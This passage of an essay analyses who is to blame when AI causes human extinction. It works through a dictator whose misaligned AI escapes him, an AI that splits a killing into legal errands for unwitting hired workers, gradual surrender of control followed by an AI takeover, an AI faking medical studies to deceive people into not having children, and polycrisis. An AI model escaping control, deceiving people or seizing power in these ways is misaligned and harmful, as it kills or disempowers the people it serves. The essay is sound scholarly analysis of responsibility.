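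## Scenarios that combine misuse, misalignment and gradual loss of control

Misuse, misalignment and gradual disempowerment are separate in the invented models, but a single extinction could involve all three. Sienicki and Sienicki note that misuse and misalignment can occur together. Shah and colleagues, who want to prevent harm, consider a mixture manageable because a developer can apply the countermeasures for each part. Attribution is harder in a mixed case because each label implies a different culprit. It helps to ask about cause, intention, authority and non-human planning at each important step, rather than once about the whole scenario.

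### A dictator who loses control

A man builds a powerful AI and tells it to bring down every government and put him in charge of the world. But he has got its goals wrong, and it escapes his control and kills everyone, including him.

Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI safety, would call this kind of case an accident. In a comment under Krueger's post, he argued that "it doesn't actually matter what you wanted to do with the AI" if you completely fail to achieve it. The outcome will look much like any other loss of control.

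Bensinger seems right about the killing itself. The man's acts helped cause it, but he did not intend it and the system planned it, so the deaths should be attributed to the system. Better alignment would have prevented them, although the world would then have had a dictator. Bensinger also gives a practical reason for keeping the developer's state of mind out of the label. He argues that if people spoke of "recklessness risk", researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that it did not apply to them.

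His rule works less well for blame. A doctor might build a system with the same flaw to cure cancer. Like the man, she knows there is a 10% chance that she will lose control, and her system also kills everyone. She may well have been reckless, but she took the risk for something worth having, while the man took it for something he should not have wanted even if it had been safe. His aim may also help explain why he lost control, since someone planning a coup can hardly invite outside experts to test the system.

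Whether he is also guilty of the killing depends on what he ordered. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers a user whose AI commits a bigger crime than the user wanted. Krook thinks the user will generally be responsible for a crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as a possibility, but not liable for an unrelated crime he did not foresee. Since 2016, English law has treated such foresight only as evidence of intention. A man who told his AI to wipe out any army that resisted had already ordered mass killing, unlike a man who told it to rig elections.

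The word "completely" also matters in Bensinger's rule. Suppose the man rules for ten years before the AI kills everyone, and spends them disarming anybody who could challenge him. He gets what he wants for a while, and nobody can stop the AI because of what he did to get it. Calling the extinction an accident would leave out those deliberate acts.

### People who run errands for an AI

A criminal recruited by a misaligned system knows that he is doing something wrong, but Krook is more interested in people who unknowingly help with a crime. An AI agent could divide a crime into errands that are legal by themselves, then hire a different person for each through an online job platform. Suppose the factory system, before it has robots of its own, hires one woman to collect a parcel, a man to rent a warehouse and somebody else to sign for a delivery, then uses their work to kill everyone a few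 months later.

Criminal law calls people used in this way innocent agents, and holds whoever knew the plan responsible for what they do. In an old English case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but not his wife, who knew nothing about the poison. Under this principle, if a user told the AI to commit the crime, the user is responsible. If the AI made the plan by itself, responsibility can be traced only to the AI, and the law does not recognise software as having a guilty mind.

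Krook considers whether the user, the AI, the developer and the hired person would be liable in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, ten depend on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no. Krook concludes that the law needs reform, but the count makes the gap in liability look larger than it is. Five of the nine "no" answers are for the AI, which cannot be liable under present law, and one of those five comes from the scenario where the user is clearly liable.

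In the extinction story, people do all the physical work, but the deaths are still attributable to the AI because it made the plan. The woman with the parcel, like the sect's courier, was working for pay rather than on humanity's behalf.

Her ignorance would be a poor excuse if she had avoided finding out. Krook notes that a "don't ask questions" attitude can count as wilful ignorance. But she might not have been able to learn much. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 job listings on RentAHuman, a marketplace that lets AI agents hire people. Of these, 99 came through automated channels, though a person may have been behind some of them. The site's data described the employer as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 automated ones, and workers saw the task but not its purpose.

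The people who run such a marketplace can do more. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the listings with one false alarm, and found that the site had no such defences. If the factory system had hired its helpers there, the site's owners and whoever gave the system the means to pay the woman with the parcel would bear more responsibility than she would.

A helper who knew the plan would be an accomplice to murder. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles in their hacking story, so that the AI gave the order and a person carried it out, participants rated the person's blame at about 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 57. Participants apparently thought that following an AI's orders did little to excuse the person.

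### Decades of surrender, then a killing

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how people could lose control without a coup, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow catastrophe ("going out with a whimper") and a sudden breakdown ("going out with a bang") caused by systems that have come to seek influence.

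Suppose that over fifty years, people gradually hand control of their businesses, ministries and armies to AI, and live comfortably. Then one system kills everyone within a week so that it can use the land for something else.

We can attribute the extinction to the system if we consider only the last week, since it planned the killing and no human wanted it. But over the full fifty years, millions of people helped make the killing possible, though hardly any of them intended it and each acted for a firm, a ministry or themselves. Their surrender of power may also have made the final takeover easier. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that once AI systems hold most of the power in a society, it might take very little for them to seize the rest. Even a system that was neither very capable nor strongly motivated to seek power might then succeed.

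If almost any AI in that position would eventually have killed everyone, the surrender of control explains the deaths better than the aims of this particular system do. The system's aims explain more if nearly all other AIs would have kept looking after people.

Either way, it would be odd to say that humanity killed itself. Suppose an old man signs over to his nephew his bank account, then his house, then the choice of his doctor, and the nephew poisons him. The nephew is the murderer, even though the old man was unwise and a solicitor who drew up the papers despite suspecting the nephew would bear some responsibility.

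The old man signed the papers himself, but many of those who die in humanity's last week would have been born after the important decisions, and many of those who made the decisions would already be dead. The generation that gave up control may deserve blame for the extinction if it had been warned, but its grandchildren did not do this to themselves.

### Persuaded not to have children

An AI could also cause extinction without killing anyone, by persuading everybody that having children is wrong.

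It might use Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who is deprived of it. A person who never exists therefore avoids all the pains of life and isn't deprived of its pleasures.

If the AI presents this argument honestly, along with the best objections, and everyone accepts it after long thought, people have chosen extinction, just as in the case where everyone agrees without any AI. The choice is still theirs even if the AI planned for them to agree. Similarly, when a doctor gives honest advice and the patient refuses treatment, the decision is the patient's, even if the doctor secretly hoped they would refuse.

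Now suppose the AI fakes medical studies showing that every child born from now on will die in agony before the age of five. Out of pity, people stop having children. Like Saunders's wife, they are carrying out a plan without knowing it, and the extinction is the AI's doing. Nobody has been killed, but the AI has deceived everyone who wanted children into not having any.

Most persuasion falls between honest argument and manipulation. The AI might say only true things but choose them to suit each listener, or befriend lonely people and keep returning to the subject until they give in. One possible test is whether people would still accept the conclusion if they learned how the AI had persuaded them. Another is whether the same methods would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. If the AI could as easily have persuaded everyone to have ten children, Benatar's argument against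 having children was not what convinced them.

Universal acceptance of Benatar's argument would itself be suspicious, since philosophers who have studied it for years still disagree about it. The argument's quality would be an unlikely explanation if eight billion people with different religions and hopes all came to accept it, and their youngest children did too when they grew up.

An AI that only encourages what someone already wants influences the decision but is not its author. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead, but it was still Chail's crime. Likewise, if most people had already decided against having children and an AI encouraged them, the decision would be mainly theirs.

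### Harms that make one another worse

Bales focuses on a "polycrisis", in which no single disaster is decisive. He assumes that, at least at first, no one dominates the world and no AI has an insatiable goal. His model consists of three claims.

1. AI will cause several harms that are worth considering separately, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, the spread of biological weapons, accidents and unemployment.
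2. These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would have done alone.
3. The total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to take seriously, not that it will happen. His main reason for the second claim is that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest. Repeated emergencies can exhaust governments and hospitals, as COVID-19 did. Rich people who can buy protection have less reason to act, and disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what to do.

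For the third claim, he describes three pathways. A few people might gain extreme power, AI systems might end up running society so that "no human hand holds the wheel", or AI might take over by force. The first two need not kill anyone, so extinction would require a further event, such as a takeover that kills everyone, or a pandemic or war that a weakened society could not survive.

Two actors can together cause deaths that neither one's aims explain. Suppose a group releases a virus that would have killed 10 million people, and a politician's disinformation campaign, which would have killed 10,000 by itself, persuades people to refuse the vaccine and attack clinics. Together, the virus and the campaign kill 500 million. Nearly 490 million of those deaths come from the combination. The group and the politician both caused them, because those people would have lived if either had not acted.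 But the politician wanted to win an election, and if the group wanted only a limited attack, neither aim explains deaths on this scale.

The combination would be someone's act if they had planned it, for example if the group had spread the disinformation itself to make the virus deadlier. A person can be to blame even for an interaction they foresee but don't plan. Someone who sets fire to a house knowing that firefighters are on strike is also to blame for how much further the fire spreads because of the strike. The later an attacker joins a polycrisis, the more obvious it is how little more harm the world can withstand.

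Failures that seem to interact may also have a single source. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between failures that spread from one service to another and failures that share a common weakness. If hospitals, banks and power stations all stopped because they relied on the same faulty model, it would be reasonable to ask who built the model and who let these services depend on it.

When there is no plan and no common source, the interaction is almost nobody's act. People's acts caused it, but no person or machine intended it, and nobody was acting on humanity's behalf. People or machines would still have launched the cyberattacks and created the virus.

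### Where the story starts

The answer to "who did it?" changes if the story starts earlier.

| Case | Starting with the last step | Starting earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | An AI killed everyone | A man tried to seize power with a system he could not control |
| Errands | People did odd jobs for money | An AI planned a killing and hired them to help |
| Surrender | An AI killed everyone | Earlier generations gave up the means to stop it |
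| Persuasion by fraud | People chose not to have children | An AI deceived them |
| Polycrisis | A weakened society could not survive a disaster | Many people weakened it, mostly for other reasons |

Looking further back shifts attention from machines to people in the dictator's case, but from people to a machine in the cases of the errands and the fraud.

Kelman (1981), in *Interpretive Construction in the Substantive Criminal Law*, found the same problem in criminal trials. A driver who has a seizure and hits a pedestrian does nothing voluntary at that moment, but he may have chosen to drive knowing that he was prone to seizures. A court can look only at the crash or also at the earlier choice. Similarly, if someone shoots at one person and kills an unforeseen bystander, a court can treat this as one event, a murder, or as two, an attempted murder and a reckless killing. Kelman argues that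 lawyers make such choices without giving reasons for them, and that the choice often decides the case before the argument begins.

If Kelman is right, people could choose whichever starting point suits them. The company that sold the dictator his system would start with his order, and his admirers with the flaw in the product. But the starting point can matter without every verdict being equally good. *Reconsidering the Relationship among Voluntary Acts, Strict Liability, and Negligence* (published online in 2009) acknowledges a huge debt to Kelman's article but denies that criminal law is radically indeterminate.

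The two columns of the table are compatible. The AI killed everyone, and a man recklessly built it to seize power. A chain of attributions can include both facts by stating who acted at each step, what they wanted and what they knew. The label "misuse" or "accident" alone leaves out part of what happened. The chain only needs to go back as far as someone had both a reason to foresee the danger and a chance to do something about it.

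A long chain should not excuse everyone in it just because each person can point to someone else. Saunders was no less guilty because his wife passed on the apple. Carro and Lagnado found some evidence that a longer chain does reduce the blame people assign. In one version of their hacking story, they split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The average blame for the user, who had asked only for money, fell from 50 to 28. Yet the user had done the same thing in both versions, and participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less.

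Being at the start of the chain also doesn't settle how much blame someone deserves. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one anonymous participant wrote that the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers "precedes all downstream actors". Developers do come early in most of these scenarios, but the makers of their computer chips come earlier still. The developers' blame depends on what they knew and could have done. If the company's tests had shown that nobody could control the system, and the company sold it to the dictator anyway, his worse behaviour does not excuse the sale.

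The objection has more force in a polycrisis, where many of the steps may be small faults or honest mistakes. Some people in that chain should be excused, but this has to be decided step by step, since some of the steps are cyberattacks, which are deliberate.
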